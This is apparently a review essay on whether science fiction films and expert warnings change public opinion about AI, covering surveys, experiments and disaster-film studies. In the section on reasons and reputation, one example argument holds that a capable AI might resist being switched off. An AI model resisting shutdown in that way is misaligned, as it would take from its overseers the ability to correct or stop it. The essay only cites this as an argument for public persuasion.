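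Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the military network in those films. Each step up in science fiction viewing raised the odds of mentioning it by about a third. But frequent viewers were no more likely to mention a danger of AI, and people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. Films had given some people a ready image of AI, as the availability heuristic would suggest, without making them more opposed to it. Many answers were only a word or two long, so they may not show everything people associated with AI.

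The effect of watching science fiction seemed to depend on other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a support score of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. But among regular viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news coverage led fans to dismiss the menacing machines in fiction, while people tended to dwell on them in conversation. They had predicted the pattern for news but not for conversation. The combinations of habits explained less than 1% of the variation in support, and the effects of news and conversation partly cancel out. According to the published coefficients, a fan who follows technology news and talks about technology nearly every day would be only about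 0.2 points less supportive than a non-viewer with the same two habits.

### Viewers who want the technology

Science fiction fans may even be keener than others on technologies that their favourite shows portray as frightening. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable). Each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale, a gap of almost one point between people who rarely watched and people who watched nearly every day. Support for terraforming rose by 0.16 points per step.

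Some of the best-known stories about mind uploading are horrific. In one episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*, someone repeatedly electrocutes a virtual copy of a person. But a frightening story can still make an idea seem possible and exciting, and viewers who like imagining the future may enjoy both science fiction and the technology it depicts.

The researchers also asked how mentally and emotionally immersed people felt when watching science fiction. People who felt more absorbed were more supportive of terraforming, but not of mind uploading, and were more inclined to think that both technologies would be developed. The researchers gave everyone who seldom or never watched an absorption score of zero, so the measure partly reflects how often people watch. It also describes how people usually feel when they watch, so it is weaker evidence about transportation than an experiment with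 a particular story.

In an earlier YouGov survey of 1,600 adults, people who paid more attention to science fiction rated both the risks and the benefits of human gene editing as more likely. If fiction does the same for AI, viewers may take both its dangers and its promise more seriously, and a survey that only measures overall support could miss this. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (2025) similarly suggests that films and news showing both good and bad AI leave people ambivalent.

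### Killer robots

People most often blame films for public fear of AI in the debate over autonomous weapons, which could choose and attack targets without a human decision. The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), asks whether we would "fear autonomous lethal machines" if science fiction had not prepared us for killer robots. Critics accuse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on these weapons, of using film images to scare the public.

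In a 2018 study, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction films and the label "killer robots" affect opinions about autonomous weapons. They describe it on Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans answered questions about these weapons and picked from a list the popular films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. Young and Carpenter randomly varied whether the film questions came before or after the weapons questions. Some respondents also read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons".

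The label made no significant difference to opposition. Carpenter had already reported this result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, where she noted that the phrase did seem to affect press coverage. In the sample as a whole, answering the film questions first also made no significant difference. With about 500 people in each half, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but would usually have missed one of 0.1.

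Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others were, and more opposed still if they had just answered questions about the films. They found this only among the most devoted fans, who were a small part of the sample. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans are worried about the weapons themselves.

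The order of the questions was random, so the larger gap among fans who saw the film questions first is some evidence that being reminded of films affected their answers. The higher opposition among fans in general could have other causes, because people were not randomly assigned to be fans. Films may still have influenced everyone else, even though the question order had no effect on them. The questions only reminded people of films they had already seen, and someone who has known about the Terminator since childhood may think of it without a reminder.

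Carpenter (2013) reported other results that fit the view that opposition to autonomous weapons doesn't depend on films. Military personnel, veterans and military families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most. These troops presumably see plenty of action films, but they also know more than most people about what such weapons would do. Opposition was also higher among people who followed the news closely.

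### How much the question shapes the answer

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned how firm this opposition was. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and found 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Support rose when he told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they would be more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say that the weapons offended "the public conscience", a standard in the laws of war that campaigners had cited.

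In another post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's added information was one-sided. He had told people about soldiers' lives and military effectiveness, but not about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She argued that a pollster who wants to know what the public thinks should ask as neutrally as possible and let people explain their reasons. She said Horowitz's results showed when people set their moral views aside for practical benefits, but did not prove that those views were weak or absent.

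Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested only favourable arguments because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, and he expected unfavourable ones to increase opposition. He also argued that no question is neutral. Asking about "autonomous weapons" mixes views about autonomy with views about weapons, since someone who opposes all weapons might object to these too. Most people know little about the subject, so they may form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one.

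Carpenter is right that a poll can't measure moral conviction by presenting only a weapon's benefits. But Horowitz's point matters more for understanding what shapes public fear of AI. If a sentence about protecting troops changes answers, many people don't have firm opinions on autonomous weapons. Yet reminding people of killer-robot films didn't change opinion in the sample as a whole. The comparison is rough because the two researchers used different samples and questions, but it suggests that a practical reason in the question can change answers more than a reminder of a film.

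### Whether viewing causes fear

Watching science fiction could seem to increase fear of AI if the genre attracts people who already fear machines, or to reduce it if the genre attracts people who already love technology. This may be one reason the surveys disagree. Existing beliefs also complicate the findings on realism, because people who already think AI could take over the world will probably find films about it more realistic.

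Asking people what influenced them doesn't solve the problem, because they may not know. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* argues that few people would say their beliefs about technology worn inside the body came from fiction, although film images may shape those beliefs without their noticing. Nader and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of where they got their information about AI. Young and Carpenter's respondents gave moral and tactical reasons for opposing autonomous weapons, but a film could have helped make those reasons persuasive.

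The measures of viewing are also crude. Someone who watches *Wall-E* every week and someone who watches *The Terminator* every week give the same answer when asked how often they watch science fiction, and any effects of the two films could cancel out. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 46% rated the portrayal of AI in *Wall-E* as positive and 9% as negative, compared with 16% and 35% for the *Terminator* films. *Great Expectations* (2019), a study of what people expect from social robots, listed 16 films and series and asked people which they had seen, how well they remembered them and how good or bad the main robots seemed. Questions like these could show whether fans of menacing robots differ from fans of friendly ones.

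People who never watch science fiction still know its plots, which also makes its influence hard to measure. In 2021, the New York Police Department cancelled its contract for robotic dogs after a public backlash. Nader and colleagues report that the machines reminded many residents of an episode of *Black Mirror* in which robot dogs hunt people, and that city council members pointed out the resemblance. Anyone who followed the news about the contract learned about the episode without watching it. News outlets also illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of Terminators. Surveys that compare heavy and light viewers will therefore underestimate fiction's total influence, because both groups have seen the same images. If these images had frightened everyone equally, the surveys would find no difference between the groups.

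That possibility makes the theory harder to test, but it doesn't support the prediction that more viewing brings more fear. The best-controlled survey found no such difference in support for AI in general, and the difference in fear in the Chapman survey was tiny. The strongest evidence for the prediction comes from the devoted fans in Young and Carpenter's study, and it concerns weapons rather than AI in general.

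Americans answered all of these questions before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few people had used anything like it. Many have since used AI themselves, which could make films matter less or make the machines in them seem more plausible. Pew recorded a sharp rise in concern in the months after ChatGPT's release, but this is hard to attribute to a change in viewing habits, because the amount of science fiction people watch is unlikely to have changed so quickly. Films they had already seen may still have shaped what they pictured when they read the news.

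## What a single film or story does to its audience

Surveys of viewing habits group together hundreds of films that people chose to watch, often years ago. To learn what one film does, a researcher can show it to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, or survey the public before and after the release of a widely discussed film. Few researchers have run such experiments with films about intelligent machines, and they have mostly chosen films whose machines are gentle or pitiable. Two disaster films, one about nuclear war and one about climate, offer more evidence because millions of people saw them and advance publicity gave researchers time to survey people beforehand.

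### A film about a robot carer

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, asked whether a film could make people more willing to use humanlike robots. They recruited 65 students but excluded three who skipped the follow-up and six who already knew of one of the films. That left 56, of whom 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with slight dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about three journalists and a man who has invented a time machine. Both are science fiction films from 2012 that last just under an hour and a half. The students found them equally absorbing, so any difference between the groups probably didn't arise because one film was more gripping.

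The students rated statements from 1 to 5 straight after the film, and again online about 16 days later. The statements measured how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, whether such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one for themselves or their relatives. The table shows how much higher the *Robot and Frank* group scored on two of these measures, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

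| Outcome | Straight after the film | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Clear idea of what the robots do | +1.00 (0.54 to 1.46) | +0.97 (0.51 to 1.43) |
| Willingness to use one | +0.16 (−0.34 to 0.66) | +0.12 (−0.40 to 0.64) |

The gain in clarity was very large (d of about 1.2) and had hardly faded after two weeks. But one of the statements on the scale was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and these students had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot support an elderly man, so the scale partly measured whether they had paid attention.

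Willingness to use a robot barely changed, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But an experiment with 56 people would detect an effect of 0.3, the average for intentions in the meta-analyses, only about one time in five. The results are consistent with the film having no effect on willingness or as large an effect as stories usually have.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on a chain of effects. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their lives better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. They estimated that this chain added 0.30 points to willingness straight after the film (0.07 to 0.70). Since the whole effect was 0.16, the other paths in their model must have lowered willingness by about 0.14. They suggest that understanding a new technology can also put people off it. The evidence for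 the chain is weaker than the comparison between films, because the study randomized which film students saw but not how they felt about robots. A student who already liked robots would have agreed both that they fitted her principles and that she would use one.

### Why a story can make a strange machine acceptable

Appel and colleagues explain their results with a psychological theory of meaning, which holds that a thing makes sense to people when they know how it relates to other things and to themselves. Most people have a settled idea of what a car or a nurse is for. They have no such idea about a walking, talking machine, and they find that unpleasant. A story can supply the idea, because its events follow from what the characters want. The viewer learns who needs the robot and what it does for him. If she is absorbed enough to imagine herself in the story, she also sees the robot as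 part of a life like her own.

A documentary or a brochure might have the same effect, so testing the explanation requires comparing a story with plain information. Mara and Appel did this in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). At a technology museum in Austria, 75 participants met Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that reproduces a distant operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Robots like this tend to unsettle people, and the "uncanny valley" hypothesis holds that a machine feels eeriest when it looks almost but not quite human. Before the meeting, Mara and Appel randomly assigned each person to read a short story with Telenoid as its main character, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing. The operator didn't know what each person had read.

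People who read a story about the robot Telenoid found it less eerie, more humanlike and more appealing than other participants did, according to the summary in OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015). Participants who read a leaflet had also learned about Telenoid, so information alone doesn't explain the difference. The design is good, but the sample is modest, and the story was about the same robot its readers met a few minutes later. A film seen a year earlier about a different machine might have much less effect.

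There is also evidence that science fiction settings weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which people used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories in ordinary settings. Viewers may find it easier to separate the real world from a story set on a spaceship than from one set in a hospital.

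The theory doesn't imply that people will like what a story helps them understand. Appel and colleagues concede that a film in which technology is a dangerous result of human arrogance might make attitudes more negative. The same process that makes a robot carer seem normal could give *The Terminator*'s audience a clear and frightening idea of what a military AI would do.

### Pity for a copied mind

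In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students part of "White Christmas", an episode of the British series *Black Mirror*, which takes a dark view of technology. In the episode, a company makes a digital copy of a person's mind to serve as her household assistant. Brandt randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first watched about five minutes, in which the copy learns what it is. The second also watched its trainer break its resistance with weeks of sensory deprivation. The third watched both parts and then saw the copy running the owner's home, about twelve minutes in all.

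Students who saw all of it felt more sympathy and concern for the copy than those who saw only the opening (p = 0.02). But the three groups gave similar answers when asked whether humanity would be better off with sentient AI, whether it deserves protection from cruelty, and whether people should be able to own it (p = 0.80). They also gave similar estimates of the chance that sentient AI will ever exist (p = 0.82). Men put that chance at 74% on average and women at 57%, a far clearer difference than any made by the extra minutes.

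Brandt's experiment had no control group that saw none of the episode, so it shows only what the later scenes added. The first five minutes may already have changed students' opinions of AI, or the episode may not have changed them at all. Of the 169 students who began, 67 didn't finish. If the longer clip led less sympathetic students to quit, the results would overstate how much sympathy it created. Still, people can plausibly pity one fictional machine without changing their opinion of AI, just as they can like one character in a crime drama and still fear criminals.

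*Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development* (2024), by Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues, tracked Twitter activity about the technologies in *Black Mirror* episodes. In most cases, engagement with the technology changed significantly after the episode first aired, and in a few cases so did the number of related patents filed per day. Twitter engagement measures attention rather than fear, since a tweet can be admiring, alarmed or a joke. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to rule out that a product launch or news story in the same weeks caused some of the changes.

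Alarming findings about the effects of science fiction can rest on weak evidence. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér's 2026 review of research on science fiction's influence, describes a 2024 study in which Kumar and Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, and 77% expected mechanisation to transform the world fundamentally by 2030. Pintér points out that we don't know what the students believed before the films. Engineering students who had watched nothing might have answered the same way.

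### *The Day After* and nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath in and around Lawrence, Kansas. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million Americans, while GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) puts it at more than 100 million. The broadcast gave researchers an unusually good chance to observe how a frightening story affects a whole country.

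The public had plenty of warning about the film. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, describes how pamphlets and school programmes told children not to watch alone, and how the National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued its first advisory to parents. Both admirers and critics insisted that the film argued for a nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their arsenals. Many viewers had therefore made up their minds about its politics before it began, and people who expect a political message are readier to argue against it.

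Crossen and colleagues surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. It had little effect on opinion about arms policy, although many people had expected it to shift attitudes significantly. The short interval kept other news from affecting the results, but it also meant that people answered before they had time to reflect on the film or discuss it at work. ABC followed the film with a studio debate that included Henry Kissinger and the astronomer Carl Sagan, so anyone who kept watching had also heard expert argument.

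For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people in the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that the film had more impact than reports of the opinion polls had suggested. This needn't contradict the telephone surveys, because someone can think about nuclear war far more than before and keep the same opinion about missiles, just as voters can expect AI to end humanity and leave it off their list of issues.

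President Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* some weeks before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was the opposite of what campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped viewers would conclude. A frightening story may persuade people that a danger is terrible without changing which remedy they favour.

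Powell found that surveys from the 1980s don't show Americans thinking war was more likely than ever, despite all the talk of nuclear disaster. These trends can't isolate the film's effect, since relations between the superpowers also improved later in the decade. But they make it unlikely that the film caused a large and lasting rise in the number of Americans who expected a war.

### Why viewers and non-viewers differ before the film starts

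Psychologists who questioned students about *The Day After* found that viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film than before. But 316 students who hadn't seen it became more favourable towards nuclear warfare over the same period. Most similar studies of the film found nothing like this. The psychologists suggested that the surrounding programmes and discussion may have made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, in less grim terms than the film did. If so, the non-viewers weren't an unaffected comparison group, because the publicity had reached them.

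Viewers and non-viewers also differ in ways unrelated to publicity. People who watch a film about nuclear war on a Sunday night may be more worried about war than their neighbours, more interested in politics, or more likely to be at home. Such differences also make it hard to tell whether robot films change attitudes. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study from 2010, found that people who had seen *Wall-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man* held more positive attitudes to robots. Pintér reports that in Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons, viewers of frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose these weapons than viewers of utopian ones such as *Star Trek*.

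A randomised screening removes this problem, but it is impractical when most of the country is going to watch anyway. A repeated panel is the next best thing. Suppose that 50% of future viewers are worried before a film and 58% afterwards, while among non-viewers the share goes from 40% to 43%. A survey taken only afterwards would show a gap of 15 points and tempt people to credit the film with all of it. Ten of those points were there beforehand. Subtracting the non-viewers' change from the viewers' change gives

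(58 − 50) − (43 − 40) = 5 points.

The calculation assumes that, without the film, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The result is unreliable if viewers were already growing worried faster than non-viewers, or if the film's publicity also affected non-viewers, as it may have done in 1983.

Researchers can also invite a random half of a panel to watch a film at home, then compare that half with the rest. If 60% of the invited half and 20% of the others watch it, and the invited half ends up 2 points more worried on average, the film raised worry by an average of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points among people who watched because of the invitation. People remain free to decline, as in ordinary life, but the sample has to be large because the effect on those viewers is averaged over everyone invited. The method also works only if the invitation itself doesn't worry people.

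### *The Day After Tomorrow* and climate change

The best-known climate film is *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004. In it, global warming shuts down the North Atlantic circulation that includes the Gulf Stream, and extreme storms bring on a new ice age almost at once. Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports the results of two nationally representative US surveys, one taken a week before the film opened and the other a few weeks after.

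About 83% of Americans who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't (d of roughly 0.35). Viewers also rated various effects on the United States as more likely, said they were more willing to act, and gave the issue a higher national priority. Leiserowitz controlled for differences between the two groups, but he could control only for those the survey measured. He surveyed different people before and after the release, so he could not measure how much each viewer's concern changed. Some of the 11-point gap probably exists because people who already cared about the climate were more likely to see the film.

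National opinion didn't shift detectably. About one American adult in ten saw the film in a cinema, so even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, the national figure would have risen by about 1 point, a change too small for two ordinary surveys to pick up.

British filmgoers, by contrast, thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely after seeing the film than before it. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed them about the likelihood of extreme impacts, how worrying climate change was compared with other global problems, whether they felt motivated to act, and who was responsible. Seeing the film made people more concerned, at least in the short term, about climate change and other environmental risks such as radioactive waste. Many were strongly motivated to act on climate change but lacked information about what they could do.

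Viewers became more worried about climate change but thought its extreme effects less likely, a split that a single question about "attitudes to climate change" would have missed. Lowe and colleagues found that viewers had trouble telling the science from the dramatisation. Someone who has watched a continent freeze within days, and knows this is impossible, may also become suspicious of less dramatic claims. The American viewers rated such effects as more likely, so the drop doesn't happen with every audience. The studies differed in their questions, country and timing, and Lowe and colleagues surveyed people at the cinema, with the special effects fresh in their minds.

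### What carries over to films about AI

Worry, perceived probability and action probably also change separately after films about AI, since the pattern doesn't depend on a film being about ice or missiles. After a film about a machine takeover, some viewers could well be more frightened of AI but think a takeover less likely, because the idea now reminds them of a film. Pollsters would count the film as a success if they asked only how concerned people are, and as a failure if they asked only how likely a takeover is.

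The comparison is weakest on past experience. By 1983, nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and millions of Americans had lived through a world war. The film reminded them of a danger that nobody doubted was real, which may be one reason it changed so few opinions. An AI takeover has no precedent. A film about one could have more effect, because it may give people their first clear picture of the danger, as *Robot and Frank* did with robot carers. It could also have less effect, because viewers have no past event like Hiroshima to look back on and can dismiss the story as fantasy.

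Some recent evidence suggests that stories change opinions more when the risks are unfamiliar. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalised AI simulations made two long-term policy risks, cuts in science funding and the cybersecurity of satellites, feel closer to participants. Compared with a short written scenario, the simulations shifted attitudes to science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and attitudes to satellite security by 0.54. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and people's politics explained more of their views on it, so those views may have been harder to move. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered just two topics, which differ in many other ways. AI gets a great deal of coverage, but its politics are still unsettled and opinions about it can still shift. Opposition to local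 data centres rose by 12 points among the Annenberg panellists within months.

Films about AI also differ in the danger they show. A nuclear explosion on screen resembles a real one, so people who fear it fear the right thing. The machine in an AI film may be a carer, a soldier, a lover or a copied mind. Experiments so far have measured people's willingness to use a robot or their pity for a digital person, but not how much a film about losing control of AI would change their estimate of that risk.

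Experience with real AI may also correct the impressions a film leaves. Pintér describes 2013 research by Bruckenberger and colleagues in which people who met a real robot on the street adjusted the hopes and fears they had gotten from films to match what the robot was actually like. Everyday use of chatbots may now have the same effect.

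## What an expert's warning does to its audience

An expert who warns about AI claims that the danger is real, whereas a film can frighten people about machines without making that claim. The audience also knows from the start that the expert wants to change their minds. If Slater and Rouner are right about why stories persuade, this puts the expert at a disadvantage, because people who notice an attempt at persuasion begin to think of objections. But an expert can answer objections and has a reputation to draw on.

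### Reasons and reputation

In the elaboration likelihood model, a listener may be persuaded by weighing the speaker's reasons. Suppose a speaker argues that an AI with almost any goal will pursue it better if nobody can switch it off, so a capable enough system may resist being switched off although nobody designed it to. The listener can ask whether AI systems have goals in that sense, and whether the engineers would notice the problem. If she finds the argument sound, she can reconstruct it later without remembering who made it, which is why, according to the model, this kind of persuasion should last. But she needs time, interest and some idea of how AI works, and the argument has to be good, because careful listeners notice when it isn't.

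A listener may judge the speaker instead of the argument. She hears that Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the technology he helped create, and assumes he would know. This takes seconds, and most people decide what to think about vaccines and bridges in the same way. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI depended almost entirely on this kind of trust, which requires her to believe that the speaker is honest as well as competent.

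A small calculation shows why honesty matters so much. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that an expert would sound the alarm 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. After hearing the alarm, she should put the chance at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

or 31%. If she suspects that he has a book to sell and would have sounded the alarm anyway, the 80% and the 20% become the same number, and his warning should leave her at 10%, however eminent he is.

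In experiments, changing the messenger usually makes little difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a text about AI's environmental impact. The text was favourable or unfavourable, and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Respondents then rated that impact from −100 (harmful) to 100 (beneficial). The unfavourable text lowered the average rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority.

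Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label credited a human expert or an AI. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories also reduced belief in them whether or not people thought it was a machine. Arguments also don't seem to need much elaboration. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, reports that a single basic argument tempered people's political views as much as customised messages or long conversations did.

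All of these messages gave reasons, so the results suggest that a speaker's standing adds little when people are also given reasons, but they are less informative about a warning without any. Wilson, who advocates a mass movement for AI safety, tested such a warning in *Effective AI Outreach*. He gave 100 people, a fifth of them friends and family, one of four short texts and asked how it had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). A text saying that experts are worried averaged 1.52, two explanations of why AI might be dangerous averaged 1.24 and 1.36, and a fictional story about gradually losing control averaged 1.88. With 25 readers per text, chance could easily produce these differences (p = 0.18). Readers spent about a minute and a half on the text about experts' worries and three minutes on each explanation.

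### When experts disagree

People who look to experts for guidance will find that they disagree. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is far more optimistic. Specialists fall into two opposed camps, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimated chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

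Experts also disagree about the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to answer the 2023 survey, of whom only 2,778 did. He declined, and told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey's questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 researchers, and concludes that on the whole they are not concerned about that threat.

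If a second, equally reliable expert told the listener in the calculation that he saw no danger, her estimate would fall from 31% back to 10%. She might also decide that neither expert knows and give both less weight. But disagreement needn't reassure her. If one expert says 1% and another says 40%, the average is about 20%, higher than the median American's estimate of 15% in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey.

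*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts contributes to the public's conflicted view of AI. This is plausible but hard to establish from surveys. They show that both groups are divided, but confusing evidence about AI could have divided each group separately.

According to the "gateway belief" model, people who learn of a scientific consensus move their own beliefs closer to it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. People who warn about extinction can't simply copy this method, because scientists have not reached a consensus on that risk.

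AI experts also start at a disadvantage. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. That belief makes people doubt the scientists, but it should also make their warnings easier to believe. Political ideology predicted views of climate scientists much better than views of AI scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and likewise found that AI was not a polarised issue, although supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

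That difference may matter when a warning relies on well-known names. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction to messages. In July, they heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. A warning from someone who profits from AI could seem especially honest, because it goes against his interest, or it could seem like advertising. The groups were small, and the results come from a commercial research firm. Respondents supported the six regulations they were asked about whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a warning that fails to frighten people need not reduce their support for regulation.

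### An evening at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 was exposed to both the speaker's reasons and his reputation. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made his case, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people working on AI safety. One was that large language models may interpret human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

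The audience's average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points, and Kestin and Soares found that the rise was largest among people who knew least about the subject. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
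| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The averages are rough because people chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its band. Someone who went from 58% to 62% would count as moving 20 points, while someone who went from 42% to 58% would count as not moving. Among the 15 who had heard a little, nine moved, all upwards, and the group's 12-point average means those nine moved about one band each.

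People at every level of familiarity began with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger increase wasn't simply a result of having more room to rise. They probably had fewer objections ready, and the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the objections raised on stage. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before and already made up their minds about it. But there were only ten experts, and even if they had been as persuadable as the people who knew "a great deal", there would have been about an 8% chance that none of them raised their estimate.

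Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which could exaggerate how much more newcomers were persuaded. Someone who has just heard an hour of striking arguments may decide that they had known only "a little" before, while an unimpressed listener still thinks they knew a great deal. Some of the persuaded people would then be counted as newcomers. The event also raised people's average confidence from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who said they had heard a little.

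The final average of 56.9% was the audience's estimate of the danger if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, not their overall estimate. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that companies will go unimpeded, and puts the risk at 57% if they do and 10% if they don't, has an overall estimate of 0.5 × 57 + 0.5 × 10, or about 34%. The AI researchers whose median was 5% answered a question without this condition, so part of the gap between them and the audience may come from the wording.

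Soares was the speaker, so he was measuring his own persuasiveness, and his co-author moderated the event. They took their main questions from earlier surveys, which gave them less freedom to choose questions that favored their result. They report that the answers were 3,734 times more likely if the event had tended to raise estimates than if rises and falls had been equally likely. But they set the size of that tendency to fit the answers they had already collected, which gives the highest ratio possible. The ratio also doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of the mood in the room. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and if they were the least convinced, the results overstate the rise.

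### News videos and articles, 2022 and 2023

People who choose to attend a talk on extinction are unusual, but earlier tests used people who had only signed up for paid surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of extinction risks, recruited them through the online platform Prolific. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises the first round. In December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people, in groups of 50, each watched or read one of ten news items and videos. Before and after, they listed events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

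On average, 40% of the group added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Somebody who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction, so the lists partly measure what was fresh in memory. No group watched something unrelated, so we don't know how much answers would have changed anyway.

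In April 2023, the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The table shows the share of each group that added AI to their list or moved it higher, and the average changes in their estimated chance of extinction and in their concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Added or moved up AI | Estimate (points) | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
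| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article, on Hinton | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video, on the White House | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

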